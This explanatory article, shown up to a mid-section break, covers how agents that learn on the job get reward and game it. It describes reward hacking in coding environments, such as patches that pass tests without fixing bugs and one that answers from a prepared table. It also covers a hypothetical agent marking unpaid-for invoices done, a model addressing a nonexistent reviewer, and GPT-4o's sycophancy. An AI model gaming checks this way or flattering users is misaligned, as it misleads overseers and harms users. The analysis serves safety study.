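# Where agents that learn on the job get their reward, and how they can game it

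## What it means for an agent to learn from reward on the job

An AI agent is a language model with software around it that lets it act, for example by running code, searching documents, sending messages or changing records. It usually works through a task in many steps. For most agents, the developer trains the model before release and then leaves its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) unchanged until the next version. When an agent learns on the job, the developer keeps changing its weights or its memory based on the work it does for real users.

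To learn from its work, an agent needs some measure of which work was good. This can be user approval, signs that a task was completed, business metrics such as sales, or the agent's own judgement. Training increases whichever measure is used, but each is only a proxy for what the developer wants.

### How reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns from scores on its own behaviour rather than from examples of correct behaviour. The agent acts and receives a number, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward actions more likely and low-reward actions less likely, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. An agent's overall way of choosing actions is called its policy.

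The size of each adjustment depends on the advantage, A = R − b, where R is the reward for one attempt and b is a baseline. *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026), a talk by the head of applied research at the training company Prime Intellect, gives this formula. Suppose an agent attempts the same task eight times, scoring 1 on two successes and 0 on six failures. With the average score of 0.25 as the baseline, each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. For each attempt, the algorithm computes the change to the weights that would make that attempt more likely. It applies that change in proportion to the advantage, reversing it if the advantage is negative. If all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. The calculation doesn't take the designer's intention into account, so a failed attempt that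 gets a 1 by mistake also becomes more likely.

Suhr and Artzi (2023), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, ran the whole cycle with real people. In a 3D game, a human player typed instructions to an agent that helped collect cards, and pressed a positive or negative button while watching it move. The researchers counted each press as +1 or −1, allowed 0.2 seconds for human reaction time, and gave each action the sign of the presses that fell between it and the next one. Only about 63% of actions received feedback, so they also passed rewards back to earlier actions, which raised the share to 82%. After each round, they retrained the model on all the data so far and put it back in front of players. Although about 7% of the rewards were wrong, the share of instructions that the agent carried out correctly rose by 15.4 percentage points over 11 rounds. That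 figure comes mainly from crowd workers who judged replays afterwards, so it did not depend only on the button presses used for training.

### Shared weights, private weights and written notes

A deployed agent can learn from experience in three ways. One, used by Suhr and Artzi, is to pool the interactions of many users and retrain a single shared model. If a company retrains often enough, every user gets a model that reflects what other users rewarded last week, or even that morning.

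A developer can also adapt a model to a single user or firm. *WASP* (2026) keeps a large shared model frozen and attaches a small set of extra weights, an adapter, for each user. It updates each adapter from that user's history of queries and responses, and the updates are not shared with other users.

The remaining option is to leave all weights unchanged and have the agent keep written notes. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), an agent with a new task retrieves a relevant skill from an external store, acts on it, and then uses the feedback to revise the store. This changes the model's behaviour by changing the text the model reads. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested a similar memory, which held verdicts on outcomes and corrections that arrived afterwards. With this memory, Mistral Large succeeded on the first try 2.6 times as often as with a fixed collection of documents. The memory also led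 to solutions for 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

Most deployed agents have frozen weights, which *Memento-Skills* attributes to the cost and complexity of continual updates. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) adds that knowledge in weights is hard to audit or delete, whereas an external store can be inspected. The two approaches can also be combined. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares adaptation through context with adaptation through weights and suggests that reinforcement learning can improve how an agent uses its stored experience. In *Continual learning for AI agents*, a post on the blog of the software vendor LangChain, Chase (2026) adds another place where a system can improve, the "harness", meaning the code, instructions and tools that every copy of the agent shares.

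An agent that learns by saving notes to memory still has the reward problem, because something has to decide which notes are worth keeping. If a task is wrongly marked "resolved", the agent saves a note as evidence that a bad method works. A person can at least read that note and delete it.

### Why developers want agents to keep learning

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) make the fullest recent case for learning after release in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*. They criticize "train-then-fix", the practice of training a system, freezing it, letting its performance decay, and retraining it when someone notices. They grant that freezing is right for some problems, such as checkers, where a program that has solved the game has nothing left to learn. But they argue that most deployed systems face a world that is too large to master in any finite training phase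 and that keeps changing for four reasons.

The agent causes some of the change. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of content changes what its users like, and so changes the data it will receive next. Other changes come from outside, through seasons, markets, regulation or worn-out hardware. Goals can also change, when a firm shifts its priorities or a new safety rule takes effect. The agent may also face situations that were not in its training data. Behdin and colleagues say that if a system in such a world still receives a reward signal after release, the best agent is one that never stops using it.

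The clearest success of learning from reward on the job is at the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 let the algorithm that assigns drivers to riders learn from live outcomes. Drivers completed millions more rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. Lyft tested the system by alternating between policies in production and comparing the results. It helps that a completed ride is close to what the rider, the driver and the company all want.

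Another attraction of training inside the customer's actual workflow is that it removes the mismatch between simulation and use. In the talk *Learning on the job*, Feng (2026) describes how agents learn the unintended quirks of a simulated environment along with its intended lessons. In one training run, network faults made about 10% of tool calls fail. The model's responses grew steadily shorter, although no rule penalised length, because longer attempts ran into more faults and any fault could lose the whole reward. In another run, the training software discarded attempts that ran out of time, so a model facing a hard problem could avoid a zero by making a burst of slow tool calls to hit the limit. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, similarly argues that simulated users are inaccurate.

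Learning on the job raises an obvious safety objection, because a developer can test a fixed policy at length before release but can't do the same with one that will keep changing. Behdin and colleagues answer that fixed policies also become unsafe as the world moves away from them. That is fair, but it shows only that keeping a policy fixed is risky too. Their argument depends on a condition they state openly, that the reward signal "exists and can be trusted". They then list click-through rates, revenue and the acceptance of suggestions as reliable feedback. This step most needs defending, because people click on things that waste their time and accept code that turns out to be wrong.

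### Four sources of reward, and 100 invoices

Developers can measure user approval through explicit feedback, which is a deliberate rating such as a thumbs-up, or implicit feedback, where they treat ordinary behaviour as a rating, such as when the user keeps an edit or asks the same question again. Often the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the feedback a response would get, and uses the prediction as the reward. Signs of completion include passing tests, a success message from a tool and a ticket marked "closed". Business metrics measure what the company cares about, such as sales or time spent in the app. To use the agent's own judgement, the developer prompts the agent or a copy of it to score the work.

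In this invented example, a firm gives an agent 100 supplier invoices to clear. For each invoice, the agent has to find the matching purchase order and delivery record and then release the payment. Ninety invoices match. The other ten don't, because an order is missing or the amounts disagree, and the agent can't fix that. The firm wants the agent to report these ten to the accounts clerk, but the agent can also mark them done, which sends the money out.

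| Source of reward | What it counts here | Ten reported | Ten marked done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' approval | Chance of a thumbs-up from the clerk | 60% | 90% |
| Signs of completion | Invoices with the status "cleared" | 90 | 100 |
| Business metric | Late-payment complaints, one point off for each | −10 | 0 |
| Agent's own judgement | Mark out of 10, from its own summary | 9 | 10 |

All four rewards are higher for the false entries, for different reasons. The clerk rates the batch the same afternoon without opening the ledger, and an honest report leaves the clerk ten extra jobs to do before going home. A clerk who checked would rate the honest report higher, reversing the first row. The status count doesn't distinguish matched invoices from unmatched ones. The complaints figure leaves out the harm, which may surface only months after the training run, when an auditor finds payments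 for goods that never came. The self-assessment fails because the agent reads its own summary, and it might be right if the agent had to reopen the purchase orders.

Simple fixes create new problems. Suppose the firm gives the agent one point for every invoice it either clears or reports. Reporting an invoice then earns the same point as clearing it and takes much less work, so the agent could send all 100 back to the clerk without losing any points.

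### When a proxy can be hacked

A proxy is a measurable quantity used as the reward in place of what the developer wants. Reward hacking, also known as specification gaming, means raising the reward without doing what the reward should measure. It can happen whenever the agent can find an action that scores higher on the proxy than another action but serves the developer's aim less well.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put the first half of this condition into mathematics. Let P(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect under the proxy, and T(π) the total it can expect under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there is a pair of policies, π and π′, for which

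P(π) < P(π′) and T(π) > T(π′).

Here the proxy P is the status count, π is the policy that reports the ten invoices, and π′ is the policy that marks them done. P is 90 for π and 100 for π′, but T, which measures what the firm wants, is higher for π.

Leaving something out of the reward does not always produce such a pair. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because no choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy and lower for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, while the owner prefers the reverse. Skalse and colleagues show that, across all possible policies, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every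 policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. There are more useful exceptions when the set of policies is finite.

If almost every proxy is hackable in principle, calling a proxy hackable does little to predict whether it will cause harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes this complaint, calls the unhackable standard too restrictive, and proposes a definition for proxies that do correlate with the true aim. That is closer to the situation of a deployed product, where developers use a thumbs-up because it usually does mean that the answer was good. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a correlation breaks down. Early in training, a high score goes with real quality, but strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual outputs, where the correlation no longer holds.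 The paper finds the same weakness whether the score comes from people, another model or a program, because every scorer reduces a complicated aim to something simpler.

The second half of the condition, finding the action, depends on the agent. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked two models to write patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug. The models tried this on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with automatic tests. Claude Sonnet 4 produced passing patches that behaved differently from the reference fix on 22.4% of the tasks. With the same tests, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%, averaged over three runs. Because both models were told to cheat, the figures measure their ability to cheat, not how often they would do so unprompted. The results still suggest that a newer model may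 be able to game a scoring rule that an older one could not.

A rising reward curve does not mean that an agent is giving more correct responses. In small simulated experiments, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows the checker accepting more and more responses while the share of correct ones eventually falls. No one can tell from the training data alone which accepted responses are correct, so someone has to audit a sample by other means.

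### What a designer checks, and what a workplace lacks

When agents learn before release, much of the defence against reward hacking comes from preparing their training tasks. Designers make and check a pre-built environment, which is a simulated task with its own scoring, before an agent trains on it. The US standards institute NIST says developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent reward hacking. According to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI, the environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, the task might be to make a table of revenue by region, and the grader might be a program that compares the result with a reference answer.

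Designers check that the task is possible, for instance by having another person solve it without seeing the answer. They also check its difficulty, since a model learns nothing from a task it always or never solves; several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%. Most importantly, they check whether the model can score without doing the work, for example by finding the solution online or by reading a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Checking takes many rounds. Brown recommends small training runs during design, because some weaknesses only appear once a model starts optimising against them.

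*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of simulated environments for agents, reports such a weakness. During training, the agent learned to put increasingly complex code in its answers, which overwhelmed the language model judging them and led it to pass wrong work. The researchers added a check on style, and the exploit stopped. They also tested the checker by altering correct sequences of actions in ways that should or should not matter and seeing whether the verdict changed accordingly.

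This kind of review misses many faults. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding tasks that the company had recommended, and estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final judgement, flagged 27.4% of the tasks, and a separate group of software engineers flagged 34.1%. SWE-bench Pro is a test set, not a training environment, and many of its faults are tests that reject good work. Tests that let an incomplete fix pass are the fault that would reward a hack, and the engineers flagged this as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks and the pipeline in 4.1%.

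Rajan's audit covers data that a coding model actually trained on. He took 873 solutions that had passed their tests but differed from the reference fix, ran each alongside that fix, and had a model review the differences. The model judged 6.9% of the solutions to be wrong. Using two model reviewers gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%, and the rate in a second training set was 5.4%. One wrong fix recognised the test's random numbers and returned answers from a prepared table. No human labelled any of the cases, so the rates are provisional. Tests are found to be exploitable more often when models deliberately try to cheat. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) had three frontier models try to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks and found exploits in 22% of them. In the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0, 53% of tasks were exploitable. Blocking one exploit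 often left another open.

Large laboratories have the same trouble with their private environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated review of every environment before and during training, and a backlog that grew faster than people could clear it. In April 2026 the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults ranging from exploitable rewards to misconfiguration. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Two months earlier, the company had discarded three days of training after a model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It could do this because it had kept a checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, from before the habit formed.

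A live workplace lacks most of the conditions that make even this imperfect review possible. The designer of the invoice task would plant the ten bad invoices and know which they were. The firm has no such list, because finding the bad invoices is the agent's job. Nobody selects the tasks either; as Brown puts it, the team discovers what users ask for as they ask. There is no reference answer to score against, and no one can give a clerk a hundred doctored ledgers to test whether the clerk's thumbs-up depends on the work being correct.

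A situation on the job also can't be rerun. In Feng's example of a customer-support conversation, the record shows how the customer reacted to the agent's reply but not how the same customer would have reacted to a different one, so the developer can no longer compare several attempts at the same task. The developer can still read the logs, return to an earlier checkpoint and use other safeguards, but most of these start after the agent has acted. The *Gaia2* team found their exploit in a simulation, where the false passes wasted some computing time. If an agent in the accounts department found the same exploit, the first sign would be ten payments that had already gone out.

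## ChatGPT's thumbs-up button and the sycophantic update of April 2025

ChatGPT lets users rate each answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings as an extra reward when it trained an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. This is sycophancy, or telling users what pleases them instead of what is true or good for them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what went wrong.

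### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints followed at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

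OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It gave the details on 2 May in its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). To build an update, OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines the promising ones in a single model. During reinforcement learning, it scores the model's responses with several reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

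The April update combined fresher data with changes to how OpenAI used feedback and to the model's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have helped tip the model into sycophancy once they were combined. The update added thumbs ratings as an additional reward signal. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

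An example with invented numbers shows how two changes that are harmless separately can together reward flattery over honesty. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If OpenAI adds the ratings with a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer gains 0.16 on the honest one, which is not enough to close the gap of 0.2. Now suppose another change narrows that gap to 0.1. The honest answer would still earn more without the ratings, but with them the flattering answer leads by 0.06. Testing either change separately would have found nothing wrong.

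OpenAI employees gave the *Times* a simpler explanation. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined the update concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That may be right, but neither of OpenAI's accounts includes a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, which is some evidence against a single cause. Chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged this sycophancy when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI restored the March version anyway because an older one would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

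It is also unclear how new the thumbs signal was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's own, the software developer Willison (2025) was surprised that the company seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had collected them for years. But in its first account, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models.

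### How approval data produces agreement

Thumbs ratings carry useful information, and OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when feedback of this general kind makes a model more sycophantic. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people usually compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns from their choices.

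Shapira and colleagues look at questions in which the user reveals a false belief. In one of theirs, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests, hesitantly, that it can. A response either agrees with the user or corrects the mistake. Take one response of each kind, and let q be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing one. In the standard Bradley–Terry model of such choices, the reward model learns scores r whose difference is the log-odds of that preference:

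r(agree) − r(correct) = ln(q / (1 − q)).

The central condition is the sign of this quantity's average over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting response. If the average is above zero, the reward model scores agreement higher on average, and light training makes the language model agree with the false belief more often, whereas an average below zero leads it to correct the user more often. The result assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly, though Shapira and colleagues also prove a version that allows for some error.

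How far the behaviour moves depends on how hard the developer trains. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each response y by a factor that grows with its reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β·r(y)).

Here β is the strength of optimisation. Suppose that before training the model wrongly agrees about muscle and fat in 20% of its answers, and that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60% of the time. The reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. The model then agrees in 27% of its answers when β is 1, 65% when β is 5, and 94% when β is 10, so strong optimisation turns a mild preference among raters into nearly uniform behaviour. If raters preferred the agreeing answer only 40% of the time, training with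 β at 5 would reduce the model's rate of agreement to 3%.

Light training can reduce agreement even when raters usually prefer it. Suppose that one in ten agreeing answers is so fawning that it beats a correction only 1% of the time, while the other nine win 60% of the time as before. Raters still choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the fawning answers lose so heavily that they pull the average log-odds just below zero, so very light training makes the model agree less. Stronger training increases agreement because it nearly eliminates the fawning answers and keeps the pleasant ones that raters like. At a strength of 5, the model agrees 63% of the time. A developer who tested the reward in a short training run could therefore wrongly conclude that a long one would also reduce agreement.

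The size of the effect also depends on how often the model agreed with the mistake before training. If it had agreed in only 0.1% of its answers, training at a strength of 5 would have raised that to 0.8%. The danger is greatest where the model already agrees in some answers and disagrees in others, which probably includes much personal advice.

To measure how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of several thousand questions and scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. They then had a separate model write several answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the chosen answer more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and more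 accurate on the rest. The reward models were small compared with commercial ones. The two sets of responses also came from different instructions, so differences in style may explain part of the gap in scores.

ChatGPT's thumbs ratings differ from this set-up in two ways. First, users rate a single answer instead of choosing between two, and OpenAI has not explained how it turns these ratings into a reward. Second, the rater is the person who asked the question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this makes the bias worse, because someone who holds a false belief tends to prefer answers that agree with it, while an independent rater often won't hold that belief. If they are right, this matters for most learning on the job, where the person giving feedback is usually the one the agent is working for.

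There is better evidence that users like agreement even when it harms them. A study in *Science* by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, as The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single sycophantic exchange made people less willing to apologise or repair a relationship, yet they consistently preferred the sycophantic models. Using a more neutral tone for the same content made no difference, one of the researchers says in WTOP's *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users* (2026). The study didn't measure thumbs ratings, but it suggests that they would reward the endorsement itself as well as the gushing style.

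### Why the review before release missed it

OpenAI ran four kinds of check on the update before releasing it. One was offline evaluation, in which the model answered fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. A test was clearly feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The offline evaluations did not depend on users' approval, so they could have caught the problem if OpenAI had included questions that tested for sycophancy.

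The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Someone who wants encouragement for a bad business plan isn't malicious, and an overexcited reply breaks no rule about dangerous content. OpenAI also measured some other faults, including hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress over time.

Expert testers came closest to stopping the update. These experienced staff talk with each new model at length, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI says that some of them found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, partly because some were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a plainer warning. A member of the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had said the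 version felt off, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against good test scores, and it went with the scores. Willison considers this the biggest mistake of the episode.

The last check was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared the results. It looked at thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. Four employees told the *Times* that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it each day. OpenAI says it went ahead because of these positive signals.

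Users probably did like the model, as the test indicated. But training had already rewarded the model for being liked, so the test could show that training had worked, but not that the reward was a good one. In the muscle example, suppose the old version agrees with the mistake in 20% of its answers and the new one in 65%, and users choose between them side by side. When one answer agrees and the other corrects the mistake, 60% of users pick the one that agrees. Otherwise they pick at random. The new version then wins about 55% of the comparisons, although it is wrong more than three times as often.

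The A/B test did add some information, because side-by-side choices and daily visits measure different things from a thumbs-up. It could have exposed a model that was slow, confusing or annoying from the first message. But all three measures can rise when a model flatters its users, and none of them depends on whether the advice was good. Testing more people would have made the result more precise without removing that bias. An independent check needs a measure that pleasing the user can't improve, such as the accuracy of the answer or the judgement of someone with no stake in the conversation.

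### The same reward in smaller steps

This was a batch update, so it is only a partial example of learning on the job. OpenAI trained a candidate model, had people review it, and released it as one of five major updates in about a year. These checks did not prevent the sycophantic model's release. A company that retrains every day or every few hours has much less time for such checks and would have to automate most of them.

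Batch updates also make a problem easier to see. Users could clearly compare the model before and after the update, their complaints arrived over a single weekend, and OpenAI had the previous version ready to restore. Gradual change might not have provoked the same reaction. Suppose the developer in the muscle example makes five updates at a strength of 1, each starting from the model the last one produced, while the raters' preferences stay the same. Agreement rises from 20% to 27%, 36%, 46%, 56% and finally 65%, the same level a single update at a strength of 5 would have reached. No step adds much more than ten percentage points, and each new version would narrowly win an A/B test against the one before.

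Once flattery becomes absurd, users start to dislike it, and their ratings may then make the model less sycophantic. This correction works only on flattery that users notice and mind. OpenAI kept the sycophantic March version in service for about a month, and made it the default again after the April rollback. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April release lasted only a few days, so it can't account for harm that built up over the spring and summer, and the cases do not by themselves establish that the chatbot caused the crises.

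### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It said it would block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some users an optional trial phase before release, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. These promises directly address OpenAI's decision to overrule its expert testers.

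In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. This should help when users later find out the advice was bad, but it does less for those who never find out or who grow fond of a chatbot that always takes their side.

OpenAI addressed sycophancy more directly in its next major model, GPT-5, released in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use, and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less for paying users.

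Shapira and colleagues derive a similar correction. They subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief, and make it just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. In the muscle example the penalty would be 0.41, which exactly cancels the raters' bias. Applying it requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a model under training may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card, raises the same worry about GPT-5. It accepts that less blatant sycophancy is a large improvement in the short term, but predicts that training against the visible kind will eventually produce a kind that people don't notice. OpenAI does not say in the card whether the scorer that supplied the reward also produced the test results. If it did, those results have the same weakness as the A/B test in April.

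Outside tests give some support. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o and faces at least 13 lawsuits over that model.

Sycophancy has not gone away, however. *FIGS* (2026), a multi-turn conversation test, found GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, sycophantic in 27.4% of the relevant cases. An instruction to put accuracy first cut this to 3.1%. But it also raised the rate of the opposite failure, in which a model is too cold or paternalistic, from 0.9% for both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to 15.5% for Astra and 25.5% for Sol. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have missed this increase and considered the instruction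 a success.

OpenAI still learns from its users in other ways. When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI continuously trained its router, which decides which model should answer a question, on signals from real use. These included when users switched models, how often they preferred particular responses, and measured correctness. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes testing the new model on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The flags only identify possible mistakes, and the score depends on whether the model's claims are correct. The GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 system cards both list information from users among the training data, but they do not specify whether a thumbs-up still counts as a reward.

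## Meta AI's heart reactions as a training reward

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a reply to leave a heart on it. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained the chatbot to earn more hearts and tested the results on live users (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). The version they trained hardest for this got 28% more hearts, but it also began saying goodbye in conversations that weren't over.

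Like the GPT-4o update, this training used a batch of past reactions rather than updating the model continuously. But Han and colleagues made a comparison that was missing from OpenAI's accounts. They trained three models that differed only in how much hearts counted toward the reward, and in one of them hearts didn't count at all.

### Why Meta chose the heart

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. To check the correlation, they related new users' first-day reactions to whether those users were still active between days 8 and 14 after first using Meta AI. They adjusted for things like how many prompts each user sent on the first day.

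When the share of replies that got a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of the user returning were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. If a user had a 50% chance of returning, an 8% increase in the odds would raise that chance to about 52%.

This is weak support for using hearts as a reward. The analysis compares different users, and people who already enjoy talking to a chatbot may both give more hearts and come back more often. A ten-percentage-point change is also very large, since only about 0.1% of messages get a heart and training raised that rate by at most 0.028 points. Even if hearts made people return at the rate this analysis suggests, that increase would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues don't report whether users in their live test came back more often.

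Companies often justify a proxy by showing that it correlates with the outcome they want. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a paper on recommendations at Pinterest, measures "successful sessions" partly because they correlate with how many days people use the service. The correlation is statistically significant, but it doesn't establish that producing more such sessions would bring people back.

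Chai Research, which runs a chatbot app, tested how reward models trained on different user signals affected conversation length and retention (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*). For each message, the chatbot wrote several replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. A reward model that predicted whether the user would keep talking made conversations 23.6% longer and raised 30-day retention by 12.1%. One that predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another raised retention by 24.7% but made conversations only 3.6% longer, so choosing between the two by conversation length would have favored the one that kept fewer users.

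### Who gives a heart, and when

Meta labeled each reply in its training data 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it didn't. A correct answer therefore gets the same 0 as nonsense if the user closes the app without reacting. Hearts were most common in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. The chance of a heart depends on both how good the reply is and how likely that user is to react at that moment, so training can increase hearts by improving replies or by making users more likely to react.

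Even a simple average of ratings can mislead when users choose whether to give them. If 80% of replies satisfy users, but dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to leave a rating, only 29% of the ratings will be positive. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated this kind of bias on a public dataset and found that the simple average differed from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points.

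Their correction groups conversations by topic, estimates the quality in each group, and weights the groups by their share of all traffic. This cut the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when they supplied rough figures for how often users give a thumbs-up and how much more often they give a thumbs-down. Without those figures, similar methods were wrong by 22 to 33 points. The correction also estimates only a system's average quality, but a training reward has to score individual replies.

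A company can reduce self-selection by choosing which replies users rate. Chai asks for a star rating on 5% of replies, although users can ignore the request. About 84% of the ratings are four stars, the maximum. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length, while one that predicted two stars or more increased it by 8.7%. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than seeking top ratings.

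### From hearts to a reward

Meta trained a reward model on one million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Hearts are so rare that a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting none, so Han and colleagues raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%. Each example contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label of 1 if the reply got a heart or 0 if it didn't.

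The reward model scored a reply that got a heart higher than one that didn't about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score for each version's replies to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts also had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. However, Meta hadn't trained any of those versions directly on hearts, so this result couldn't show what would happen once training pushed the score up.

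A heart, like a thumbs-up, rates one reply instead of comparing two. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of comparisons and randomly discarded one reply from each pair. A reward model trained on the remaining replies was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two replies. But every pair in that dataset had a label, whereas users choose when to react, and the experiment doesn't reproduce that problem.

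Han and colleagues then trained the chatbot, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on the heart reward combined with scores from a helpfulness model, trained on expert annotators' comparisons, and a safety model, trained on examples of harmful replies. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every run. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" model and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one, which was still less than a quarter of the total. At each step the chatbot wrote four replies to a prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

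The weights set how much helpfulness the model can profitably give up for hearts. Meta used a separate set of prompts for each reward, but the trade-off is easier to see if every reply gets all three scores:

total reward = 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety + w × hearts.

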